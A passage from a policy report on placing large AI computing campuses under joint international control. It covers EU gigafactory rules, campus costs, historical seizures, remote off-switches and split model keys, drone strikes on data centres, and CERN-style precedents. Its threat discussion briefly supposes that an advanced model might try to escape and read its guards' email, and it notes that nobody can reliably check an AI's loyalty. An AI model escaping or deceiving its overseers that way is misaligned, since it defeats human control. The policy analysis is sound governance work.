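EuroHPC shares title and computing time among several states but leaves operating control with the host, so it wouldn't count as conversion under the six rights. Its members didn't need conversion, because they wanted access to computers and weren't afraid of what Germany or Finland might do with them. Its shared title is a modern computing equivalent of Euratom's formal ownership of nuclear fuel.

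### The newest rules, for AI gigafactories

In January 2026 the EU extended this system to its planned AI gigafactories, with all national delegations voting in favour (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, 2026). An earlier Council note, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), estimates that each gigafactory would cost €3 to 5 billion, too much for the public funding that pays for research computers. Companies would therefore provide most of the money.

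Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match that amount. A consortium of companies and other partners pays the rest, plus all the running costs. If the EU and the states each paid 17%, the consortium would pay the remaining 66% of the capital cost.

In return, the Joint Undertaking owns the EU's part of the equipment for at least five years, or longer if there is a major upgrade. The EU and the states each receive access time in proportion to what they paid. If the EU's share later passes to the consortium, the EU takes the remaining value in computing time instead of cash. This arrangement suits a joint body that wants to use chips more than own them.

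The EU can also promise to buy access time of the same value instead of taking ownership. The first call for bids seems to have taken this approach. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) announces that the Joint Undertaking and several states will jointly buy computing time from the winning sites. This is the contract for computing time, one of the five routes, and it covers only part of the capacity.

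Every gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that pay for the site. The consortium needs its approval in advance for:

- access agreements with users outside the EU that raise security concerns;
- a change in ultimate ownership or control, the removal of critical assets from the EU, or a major financial restructuring;
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

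The list does not include training runs, and the regulation protects the consortium's "management and operational autonomy". The governments can stop the consortium from selling the site to a buyer in Texas, but they have no general power to stop it from training a dangerous model. An AI treaty could copy this body almost unchanged, but would have to add training runs to its list.

The voting rule would also be worth borrowing. When the Joint Undertaking's board decides matters for a gigafactory's public body, each state's vote depends on how much it has committed to that site, and a decision needs 75% of all votes, including those of absent members. The EU holds half the votes on other gigafactory decisions. If it also holds half on these, and the host country provides all the national money, neither the EU nor the host can decide anything without the other. For a campus in Texas, the equivalent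 would be a board on which the US government and a group of partners each held half the votes.

Under the regulation's one provision for existing sites, a EuroHPC "AI factory", a smaller public computing centre, may expand into a gigafactory. The EU's past spending on the site counts towards the 17%, and a private consortium then joins and pays for the expansion. This moves a public site towards private control, the reverse of what a treaty would do at Abilene, but it shows that a joint body can credit past investment when a site changes hands.

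A gigafactory may also consist of several sites in different countries, provided they are under one consortium, have very fast connections, and include at least one site of full gigafactory size. Negotiators of a facility cap should look at this clause carefully, because a cap on individual sites might count a single "integrated technical entity" as three or four separate ones.

The amendment also removed the 2021 regulation's requirement that use of EuroHPC's supercomputers focus on civilian applications. The vote was lawful and unanimous, but a qualified majority would have been enough to pass the change. States that wanted a converted campus to stay civilian would have to put the restriction in a clause that a majority vote could not change.

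All this has moved quickly by EU standards. The Commission proposed the amendment in July 2025, the Council adopted it six months later, and the call for bids opened on 30 July 2026. The EU and national governments have set aside up to €10 billion for up to seven sites, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call* (2026). Bids were originally due on 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) announces an extension and now shows dates of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Before the extension, the EU expected to choose the winners around the start of 2027, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

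The EU needed about a year to go from a proposal to a call for bids, even though its members already had a joint body, a common court and a budget. The United States and China would probably take longer.

### What a gigawatt costs each year

A joint body would have to keep paying for its campus after the handover. Epoch AI puts the purchase price of a new campus at $38 billion per gigawatt. To convert this to a yearly cost, it multiplies the price of each part by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price that the owner must earn back each year to cover the equipment and the cost of the money tied up in it. Chips have a higher factor than buildings because they wear out or become obsolete sooner.

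For a campus with 1 gigawatt of IT power, the sum is roughly as follows:

1. Servers and networks: $26 billion × 0.24 = $6.2 billion. This factor corresponds to a life of about five years.
2. Buildings, land and utility works: $12 billion × 0.13 = $1.6 billion.
3. Electricity: the model assumes that the computers draw 71% of their maximum on average and that cooling and other losses add 14%. That comes to about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $0.6 billion at 8.34 cents each.
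4. Staff, maintenance, taxes and water: about $0.1 billion.

The total is $8.5 billion a year, but it depends heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI puts it at about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. The model describes a large American cloud company. Governments can usually borrow more cheaply, so a joint body might pay somewhat less.

CERN, the usual model for a shared laboratory, has had an annual budget of around 1.3 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.6 billion) in recent years. A one-gigawatt campus would cost about five times as much a year, or eight times if its chips lasted only three years. The public money for all seven European gigafactories would fund such a campus for little more than a year. The EU's 17% share of the computing equipment for a single gigawatt would cost $4.4 billion, nearly as much as its whole basic contribution to EuroHPC.

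Sales of computing time could cover the cost of the campus. Scaled up to a gigawatt, the Carnegie Endowment's revenue estimate comes to nearly $24 billion a year, almost three times what the campus costs. Prices might fall, but a joint body that sold computing time would probably not need subsidies. Buying all of the campus's computing time at market rates would be a bad long-term plan for the members, because they would pay nearly $24 billion a year for something they could own for $8.5 billion.

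Relying on income from customers would also make a safety pause expensive. Electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost, so switching the chips off saves little. If the members shut down for three months because they feared a model, they would save about $150 million on power, still owe around $2 billion in other costs, and lose perhaps $6 billion in sales. Finance ministers would press for a restart within weeks unless the members had a way to limit or cover the loss, such as pausing only training while continuing to serve older models, or building up a reserve in normal years.

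## Could the host state take the campus back?

Even if a joint body bought the chips at Abilene, took over the lease and funded the site's operation, the campus would still be in Texas. American police could reach the gate within minutes, American courts would decide who may enter, and the power would come through an American substation. If Washington decided to take the chips back, the other members' shares in the joint body would not prevent it.

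A treaty could forbid the host state to take the campus back, as the Ispra agreement forbids Italy to search or expropriate the site without permission from the European Court of Justice. That clause works because Italy obeys the court. No court has comparable authority over the United States or China, and in American courts a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty.

A host can also regain control without sending the police, by refusing visas to foreign engineers, rationing electricity or ordering the operator to hand over data. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that foreign governments could gain such leverage over American AI sites in their territory, and that moving a site to escape it would be very expensive. Foreign partners in a Texas campus would have the same worry about the US government.

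### Iran's tenth of a French plant

In the 1970s Iran bought into Eurodif, the French-led uranium-enrichment consortium. The Shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, in exchange for the right to buy 10% of the enriched uranium, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. It held its shares through Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, so its indirect stake in Eurodif was 10%.

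After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled the contract and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. Iran then demanded its loan back, while French companies demanded compensation for cancelled orders. The companies asked French courts to freeze the loan repayments, so the host country's judges were deciding what the foreign partner could collect. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) covers this dispute. France later repaid $330 million of the loan as part of an agreement to go to arbitration, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News*.

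By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. Its foreign minister came to Paris to settle the dispute but asked for enriched uranium at the last moment, and his French counterpart didn't sign, according to newspaper accounts in the Los Angeles Times article *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The settlement at the end of that year gave Iran $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, but no fuel. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered any uranium to Iran.

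Iran nevertheless remained a shareholder. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no right to uranium or technology. Sofidif did little more than sit on Eurodif's supervisory board and pass on dividends. In 2007 France blocked Iran's dividend too, to comply with UN sanctions.

Eurodif is better evidence of how little a share is worth once the host and the shareholder fall out than of hosts cheating their partners, because Iran cancelled first. France never had to confiscate Iran's shares, since the plant operated under French law alone and Iran could not make it deliver. Iran also waited twelve years for a final settlement, and an AI campus could replace all its chips twice in that time.

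### Egypt and the canal company

In 1956, Egypt confiscated the company that ran the Suez Canal. The company was registered in Egypt but managed from Paris. The British government owned about 44% of the shares, French investors held most of the rest, and the concession had twelve years left. President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced the nationalisation in a speech on 26 July, six weeks after the last British troops had left their base beside the canal. Egyptian teams took over the company's offices that evening.

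In September most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through the canal walked out, with the old company's encouragement. Egyptian pilots and new recruits from abroad kept traffic moving, though Britain and France had expected it to stop. Israel, Britain and France then invaded, but American financial pressure forced the British and French to halt within days of landing, and their troops had left by Christmas. Egypt had sunk ships to block the canal, which reopened the following spring. Egypt kept the canal and agreed in 1958 to pay the old company's shareholders about 28 million Egyptian pounds.

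The Suez Canal Company's shareholders received some compensation but lost control of the canal. Members of a joint AI project should expect much the same if a powerful host seized a campus, and compensation would not make up for the loss, because they shared the site to control what could be trained there. They would also have less hope of recovering it by force. Britain and France failed to regain the canal from Egypt, and no coalition is going to retake a data centre in Texas from the United States, a far stronger country.

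### A similar plant in every country

The American consultants who designed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946 thought a UN guard at its plants could be "little more than a token" against the host's army. Instead, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority's charter spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. Each country could choose where within its borders a plant would stand, but not whether the balance required one there. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the other countries would still have similar plants on theirs.

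To slow the host down, the consultants also proposed that the Authority keep stockpiles small, store material in forms unsuitable for bombs, and choose the least dangerous designs for its plants. They expected that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. The seizure would clearly warn the other countries, which would have that year to prepare.

An AI campus would give the other governments far less time, because the host could switch chips from serving customers to training within a day. At a third of its peak speed, Colossus 2 would need about 16 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold in Forethought's treaty. In that time the other governments would have to notice the run, agree on a response and perhaps start a run of their own, which would set off the race that the joint project was supposed to prevent. Refitting campuses with inference-only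 chips might restore some of the delay, if those chips prove hard to use for training.

Spreading sites among countries needs no new technology, but most of the computing capacity is in the United States today, so there would be no balance until another country built a comparable site. A rich country with enough electricity could build a counterpart to Colossus 2 in a few years, provided the US government let it have the chips.

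### Off-switches for nine governments

Forethought's plan to put half the computing outside the United States would create a similar balance. Its kill switches would also let the leaders of all nine founding members disable whatever the host seized. The aim is to stop the United States from creating AGI with its partners' help and then taking full control of the sites.

How much protection an off-switch gives depends on how it works. If it cuts the power, the host's electricians can reconnect it, and if it sends the chips a command to stop, the host can unplug the network cable first. A sturdier design would let each chip run only while it keeps receiving new permissions, signed with a digital key that the partners hold. If the host unplugged the cable, the chips would stop when the last permission expired, so permissions that last a day would give the host at most a day of computing.

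The host would still have the chips, though, and its engineers could spend months trying to remove the lock. Cutting the power is possible today, but no one has tested whether a permission lock can withstand a determined government that has the hardware in its own laboratory. No government is known to hold an off-switch for an AI campus in another country.

Forethought's version has another weakness. The United States is one of the nine founders, so if each founder's leader can switch off any of the project's data centres, the US government could switch off its partners' half a few minutes before seizing its own. Requiring three governments to act together would prevent this, but three heads of government would then have to agree on a shutdown after soldiers had already reached the campus.

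### A model in nine pieces

A host that takes the chips might also take the models on them. To prevent this, Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights, if technically feasible, and giving each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to decrypt the model.

States could already do part of this by storing a finished model in encrypted form and splitting the key among several holders. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that a chosen number of holders, such as any six of nine, can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

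A model is harder to protect while it is running. Chips normally need readable weights to answer a question, so the weights of a model that serves customers sit in the memory of thousands of machines on the host's soil. Chip makers sell processors that hide such data from the company operating the server, but these are designed mainly to protect against hackers and dishonest staff. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protections, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, much less than a government that had seized a campus could spend.

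The host could also train the model again. If it still had the code, the data and enough chips, dividing the weights would delay it by only the length of one training run, perhaps a few weeks. Dividing the weights therefore needs to be combined with working off-switches.

### Spare parts and foreign engineers

Partners that supply chips and chip-making equipment can refuse to deliver more or, as Forethought suggests, threaten to sell to China instead. Governments already use export controls to cut off supplies, so this safeguard is available now.

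Cutting off the host's chip supply works slowly. Russia has struggled to get advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, yet in October 2026 the technology company Yandex still had three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*. If a tenth of the working chips at a seized campus failed each year and the host got no replacements, it would still have 90% of them after one year and 81% after two. The campus would fall behind the frontier, but the host government could finish a dangerous training run in less than two years.

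The threat of a chip embargo also works better against some hosts than others. The United Arab Emirates cannot make its own AI chips, so an embargo would eventually ruin any campus it seized. An embargo against the United States, which designs most of the leading chips, would also hurt the partners' own supply.

States could already use foreign staff as a safeguard, by making the campus hard to run without them. But this has limits, as Egypt showed when it kept the Suez Canal running with new recruits after foreign pilots left. A campus in Texas would have many American engineers nearby, including those who built it, and they would know the machines better than Egypt's recruits knew the canal. The host could also expel the foreign staff, as North Korea did with its inspectors, or arrest them.

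Foreign staff would be more useful for raising the alarm. If they saw an unauthorised job in the queue, or if the host removed them, their governments would know that something was wrong. With some warning, they could also wipe the model weights stored on the site, but the host would have strong reason to act without warning.

### How much computing the host would keep

How much computing the host has after a seizure depends on both the division of chips and the off-switches. Let *h* be the host's share of the project's computing and *k* the fraction of that share that its partners can disable. After a seizure, the host has *h*(1 − *k*) of the original total, and its partners have 1 − *h*.

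| Fraction disabled (*k*) | Host keeps if *h* = 0.5 (partners have 0.5) | Host's computing relative to partners' | Host keeps if *h* = 0.8 (partners have 0.2) | Host's computing relative to partners' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | equal | 0.80 | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | three-quarters | 0.60 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | half | 0.40 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | a quarter | 0.20 | equal |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | a tenth | 0.08 | two-fifths |

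If the chips are split equally between the host and its partners, even an off-switch that disables only some of the host's chips leaves it with less computing power than they have. If the host has four-fifths of the chips on its soil, the partners must disable three-quarters of those to match it. In general, if the host has a share *h* of the chips and the partners disable a fraction *k* of them, the two sides are equal when *h*(1 − *k*) = 1 − *h*, or *k* = 2 − 1/*h*. If the United States had the same share of the project as it has of the world's AI computing, about 75%, its partners would have to disable two-thirds of the chips in the United States to match it. Since nobody knows how well the switches would work, moving chips abroad is the safer of the two measures.

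The formula's most important omission is copied weights. A host that has a copy of the project's best model doesn't need to train anything. It can run the copy on its remaining chips, or on ordinary commercial ones, and use it for weapons work or further AI research. Even if the partners disabled every chip at the campus, making *h*(1 − *k*) zero, the host would still have the model.

The formula also ignores chips outside the project. For example, a project might have 2 million H100-equivalents, split equally between the host and its partners, while the host's companies own another 3 million at sites below the facility cap. Even if every off-switch worked, the host would still have 3 million against its partners' 1 million.

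Shares also don't show whether the remaining computing is enough to be dangerous. If the partners disabled 90% of Colossus 2, the rest would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months at a third of peak speed. The value of *k* would also fall as the host's engineers repaired or unlocked chips. The partners' half might be spread across eight countries that disagree about how to use it. If the United States also had switches that disabled 90% of that half, an equal split would leave each side with 0.05 of the original total, and the two sides would still be equal.

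### When a partner or an outsider attacks

Every off-switch that protects the partners from the host could also be used to shut down the campus wrongfully. Suppose each of nine governments could shut it down alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of misusing its switch or losing control of it to hackers. The chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 9% per year (1 − 0.99⁹). Based on the Carnegie Endowment's revenue estimate, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $65 million in sales for each day it was off.

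An outsider could disable a campus by attacking it, without needing an off switch. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and fire-suppression systems added water damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but these are meant to stop intruders, as AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out.

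Some of the damage was permanent. In September Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). A second site in Bahrain had been damaged in April.

These were cloud data centres rather than giant AI campuses, but attacks in Russia came closer to hitting the kind of site considered here. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones shut down a Yandex data centre at Sasovo that housed two of the three supercomputers the company used to develop its AI model, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Within days drones hit two more Yandex sites, and one of them also closed completely, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*.

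A larger campus would be no harder to find, and an attacker could shut it down without destroying the chips. Brookings notes that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Operators can add reinforced walls, jammers and air defences, but these are expensive and may not stop a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones.

Joint ownership might deter some attackers, since bombing the campus would destroy several countries' property and could kill their engineers. In the Gulf, however, foreign connections seem to have attracted attacks. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and funds in the region to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that help Iran's enemies,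 according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). A government that bought a share in such a campus might also take on some of the risk of attack.

Spreading the computing across several sites would reduce the loss from any one strike. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports, citing six people, that the UAE plans to split up its campus, though the plan isn't final. But sites near each other can be hit together. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into physically separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, and a single wave of drones hit two sites in the UAE. Sites in different countries would be better protected, and any one host would gain less from a seizure.

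The project would need copies of its models in several places too. Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain. But each complete backup is another copy that a host or a spy could steal. Forethought's division of the weights would ease this conflict. If six of nine pieces are enough to open a model, three founders could lose theirs in a war and the other six could still recover the model.

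## Could a joint body run the campuses, and would that be safer?

Even if the host state keeps its promises and never tries to take the campus back, the member states would still have to run it. They would have to buy new chips every few years, keep engineers whom companies want to hire, and agree on what to train. And a joint campus, however well run, might be more dangerous than one that had been switched off.

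Advocates usually cite CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as evidence that a joint body could run the campuses competently. Abecassis and colleagues, for example, cite it and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for a multinational AI partnership. The fusion project ITER and the satellite consortium Intelsat are also useful comparisons because they had very different outcomes.

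### CERN started from an empty field

The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory in 1949. He seems to have been worried about decline, according to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, a self-labelled "~propaganda" essay. Governments signed CERN's convention in July 1953, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. They chose Switzerland for its neutrality, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* notes, and built the laboratory on farmland outside Geneva. No country handed over an existing laboratory, so CERN offers some evidence about running a joint site but none about taking over an existing one.

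Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and a simple majority usually decides, according to Chatham House. Members pay in proportion to national income. Germany covers about a fifth of the budget but has one vote, the same as Estonia.

Washington would hardly accept that bargain for AI. If the nine founders in Forethought's plan paid according to the size of their economies, the United States would pay roughly 60% of the bill but have only one of the nine votes. If the United States and China were the only members, one vote each would give both countries a veto.

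CERN, which straddles the French-Swiss border, has a treaty organisation's usual immunity from the host countries' police and courts. Chatham House argues that this status and direct funding from governments leave CERN better shielded from political pressure than any national laboratory.

Immunity is awkward when the work might be dangerous. Before CERN started its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, most of them its own staff, to review the risk. They found no danger, because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, and a committee of outside scientists agreed. Courts in the United States and Germany dismissed attempts to stop the collider. The physicists' argument was very good, but if it had been bad,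 only CERN and its member governments could have acted. An AI laboratory would have no comparable evidence from nature that its work was safe.

CERN also has no secrets to protect. Its convention requires it to publish its results and keep out of military work, which made it easy for rivals to cooperate. CERN had agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, and Russia was an observer from 1991 to 2022, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council suspended that status. It let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access.

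CERN had already published most of what those scientists took home. If a joint AI campus expelled its Chinese or American engineers, they would leave knowing methods that the remaining partners wanted to keep secret.

In October 2026, CERN announced a partnership with the French company Mistral to build Flare, a large AI model trained on simulated particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. Neither side gave a budget or a date. CERN turned to a company even though it has about a million terabytes of data and thousands of capable physicists, so a new treaty body with neither would presumably need contractors even more.

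### ITER and payment in parts

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. The EU, as host, pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. The members contribute mostly finished parts instead of cash, because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them.

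South Korea and Europe each make some of the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel. The sections have to be welded together, but engineers found that some of the welding surfaces were outside the specified dimensions. They also found cracks in cooling pipes on the heat shields. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up the vessel's assembly over safety questions, and the repairs have taken years.

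In 2006 the members expected ITER to cost about €5 billion to build and to start up in 2016. By 2024 the usual estimate was around €20 billion, and ITER's management said it would need about €5 billion more. Under the schedule it presented that year, research would start in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039. The total cost is uncertain because each member pays for its own parts and nobody has to publish a common set of accounts.

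An AI campus should avoid in-kind contributions if it can. If members could contribute equipment instead of money, as under Forethought's draft treaty, a government might well prefer to send its own industry's chips. A site with half Huawei and half Nvidia chips would need two sets of software and would struggle to use all its chips in one training run.

Having members contribute components instead of money helps hold a partnership together. Russia is still a member of ITER and delivered a large magnet after invading Ukraine. ITER would have had to find another manufacturer for Russia's components, whereas CERN could manage without Russia.

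### Intelsat was fast because one company ran it

The United States and a group of mostly Western countries set up Intelsat under interim agreements in August 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Intelsat had a working satellite, Early Bird, in orbit by April 1965. This was possible because Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, had already ordered it from an American manufacturer.

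Comsat, the American member, held 61% of the votes, western European countries 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia the remaining 8.5%. New members could take up to 17% in total, with every existing share shrinking in proportion, so Comsat's share could fall no lower than 50.6% (61 × 0.83). But on important matters, including budgets and contracts, Comsat needed the support of partners holding at least 12.5% of the votes.

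Comsat also managed Intelsat. It bought mostly from American firms, which annoyed the Europeans, and the US government protected Intelsat from competition. When France and West Germany built their own satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they didn't use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition was one reason Europe developed the Ariane rocket. Partners in a joint body will likewise try to become independent if they need the leader's permission to compete.

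Permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973. They limited any member to 40% of the votes on the board and tied each member's share to its use of the satellites. Intelsat's own staff took over from Comsat by the end of the decade, and the American share had fallen to about a quarter by the 1980s. Washington could accept this because every country that joined and built a ground station made the network more useful to American callers.

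Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* copies the idea of an interim treaty, whose members would make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The timing is a weakness because a government that already had AGI might see no reason to give up votes. A new member doesn't improve an AI model the way a new ground station improved the telephone network.

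Intelsat later lost its protected position when the United States began to license private competitors in the 1980s. Having more than 140 member countries made it hard for Intelsat to compete, and it became a private company in July 2001. If members privatised a converted campus in the same way, they would no longer control it jointly.

### Which precedent fits an AI campus?

| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat | Large AI campus |
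|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first operation | 4 years from signing | 28 years from signing, on the 2024 schedule | 8 months from signing, with a satellite already on order | About 8 months from land clearing at Colossus 2 |
| Secrecy | Publishes its results | Members share the know-how | Modest | Very high |
| Commercial value | Low | None for decades | High | Very high |
| Votes | One per state | Shared, with weights for some decisions | Weighted by investment | Undecided |

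Intelsat is the closest match on speed and commercial value. CERN is the best example for a host agreement, and ITER is mainly a warning about procurement. None of these three had to guard anything as valuable as model weights. Urenco had valuable secrets, and Khan stole them.

*Building CERN for AI*, a European plan from the Centre for Future Generations, is named after CERN but organised like ARPA, the American research agency that gave its programme managers wide freedom to spend. It would cost €30 to 35 billion over three years, somewhat more per year than a one-gigawatt campus. Planners who want speed seem to readily give up CERN's council of governments.

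People mean different things by a "CERN for AI". RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviews CERN's history and distinguishes five concepts that use the name. It proposes to assess their value with Michael Porter's "five forces", a business strategy tool that looks at existing rivals, new competitors, substitutes, suppliers and customers. RAND chose it because nobody agrees on what such a body would be for, and asking the same questions about each version could show which would be worth the most.

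The same questions apply to a converted campus. Its suppliers would have strong bargaining power, since it would need chips from Nvidia or very few others. Its customers could go elsewhere, as Eurochemic's did. New competitors could set up just below the cap, and a smaller site with a better algorithm could substitute for a larger one. A joint campus would have a strong competitive position only if a treaty banned most of the competition, and its managers would then have less reason to run it well.

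### The case for switching the campus off

Governments would cap AI sites because nobody can be sure that the models trained there will stay under control. A model doesn't become easier to control when its engineers work for nine governments instead of SpaceXAI, so the reason for stopping a company from doing a dangerous training run would also apply to a treaty body.

The objection to exempting a joint body from the compute limit takes a different form depending on how high the limit is. If it is low enough that runs slightly above it are probably safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and exempting one body will look like favouritism. If it is so high that a run above it could cause a catastrophe, the joint body shouldn't exceed it either. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* includes no exemption for a joint project in its draft,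 although related plans do.

A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend in public. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for now but forbids all other members to have them, and India has refused to join for decades, largely because of this inequality. Members of an AI treaty who had shut down their own sites could make the same complaint about the joint campus, especially if it were in Texas.

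Some of those most worried about extinction therefore want a ban that applies to everyone. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, argues that no actor anywhere should build superintelligence. It opposes a unilateral American ban on new data centres and proposes that countries monitor data centres under international agreements instead. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, aims in its preamble to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions", which leaves room to reconsider if safety research succeeds.

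A single project also concentrates power. Forethought argues in its work on AGI and world government that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. It therefore wants temporary rules and firm promises to outsiders, as well as a coalition of democracies. Constraints on whom the AI obeys would need a two-thirds vote and should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. That would help if the constraints work, but nobody yet knows how to reliably check an AI's loyalty.

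Forethought's proposal has become less convincing to its author since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up less dramatically, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe enough. Either would weaken the case for an international project. He also worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions.

If there were only one project, outsiders would have no comparable model to check its claims against. CERN dealt with a similar problem by having two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, build separate detectors on the same accelerator. Both found the Higgs boson in 2012, and physicists trusted the result more because the teams had worked independently. A joint AI campus could give two teams their own share of the chips and pay each to look for faults in the other's models. Two teams would cost more than one and give more people access to secrets.

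### What a joint project might still prevent

But the realistic alternative may be a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of racing: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. Competition rushes safety work and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it, and the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues for merging the leading efforts into one secure and transparent project.

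Whether a joint body would be safer depends heavily on the alternative, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose, for illustration, that every frontier training run has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, though real risks would be less uniform.

- Five companies that each do one run a year would have about a 39% chance of a catastrophe within ten years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).
- A joint project that does one run a year would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If its extra care halved the risk of each run, this would fall to about 5%.
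- If nobody did any such runs, there would be no risk from this source.

So conversion looks safer than a race but riskier than a halt. But a campus would be converted only if a cap were already in force, and a cap that works has already stopped the race to exceed it. In that case, the joint campus brings back a risk that the treaty had removed. Advocates can count the end of racing as a benefit of conversion only if they can show that the cap would fail without it.

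They may be able to, because algorithms improve. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training a model like GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, though some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware. At that rate, in two and a half years a site with a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power could match what Colossus 2 can do now. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but that would mean closing more and more ordinary businesses.

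Rendall and colleagues think that in the long run better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They also think an international monopoly faces some of the obstacles that defeated the 1946 plans. They argue that joint safety research might succeed even if other schemes fail, because it raises the odds that whoever deploys superintelligence first will know how to align it (make it pursue what people want). This is a good reason to share safety research, but it doesn't show that the researchers need a gigawatt of power.

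A stronger argument is that a joint body could pause, and CERN offers some support for this. The Large Hadron Collider is shut for an upgrade that should end around 2030. CERN can leave its most valuable machine idle for years because no other laboratory is about to overtake it and no customers are waiting for its output. A joint AI campus with a real monopoly could pause just as easily, provided that it had public funding and didn't depend on sales.

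Advocates also compare advanced AI with dangerous germs. *We can prevent AI disaster*, which supports the single MAGIC laboratory, points out that governments already ban work on lethal pathogens or confine it to high-security laboratories. Smallpox is one example. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school died of smallpox, probably caught from a laboratory in the same building. Most laboratories then destroyed or gave up their stocks of the virus. Since the 1980s, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held it, and the World Health Organization inspects both.

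Keeping smallpox at only two laboratories has reduced the chances of an accident, and no outbreak has started at either. But both are national laboratories, so this is evidence for concentration and inspection, not for joint ownership. An advanced AI model, unlike smallpox, might also try to escape and might be able to read its guards' email.

### What should the chips do after conversion?

The objection to exempting a joint project applies mainly to frontier training, and a converted campus could do other things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists several possible aims for a "CERN for AI": computing for any large research project, frontier training, public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or safety research. A converted campus could also serve existing models to customers, which already takes up much of the computing at these sites.

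| Use of the campus | Main risks that remain | Does it need a site above the cap? |
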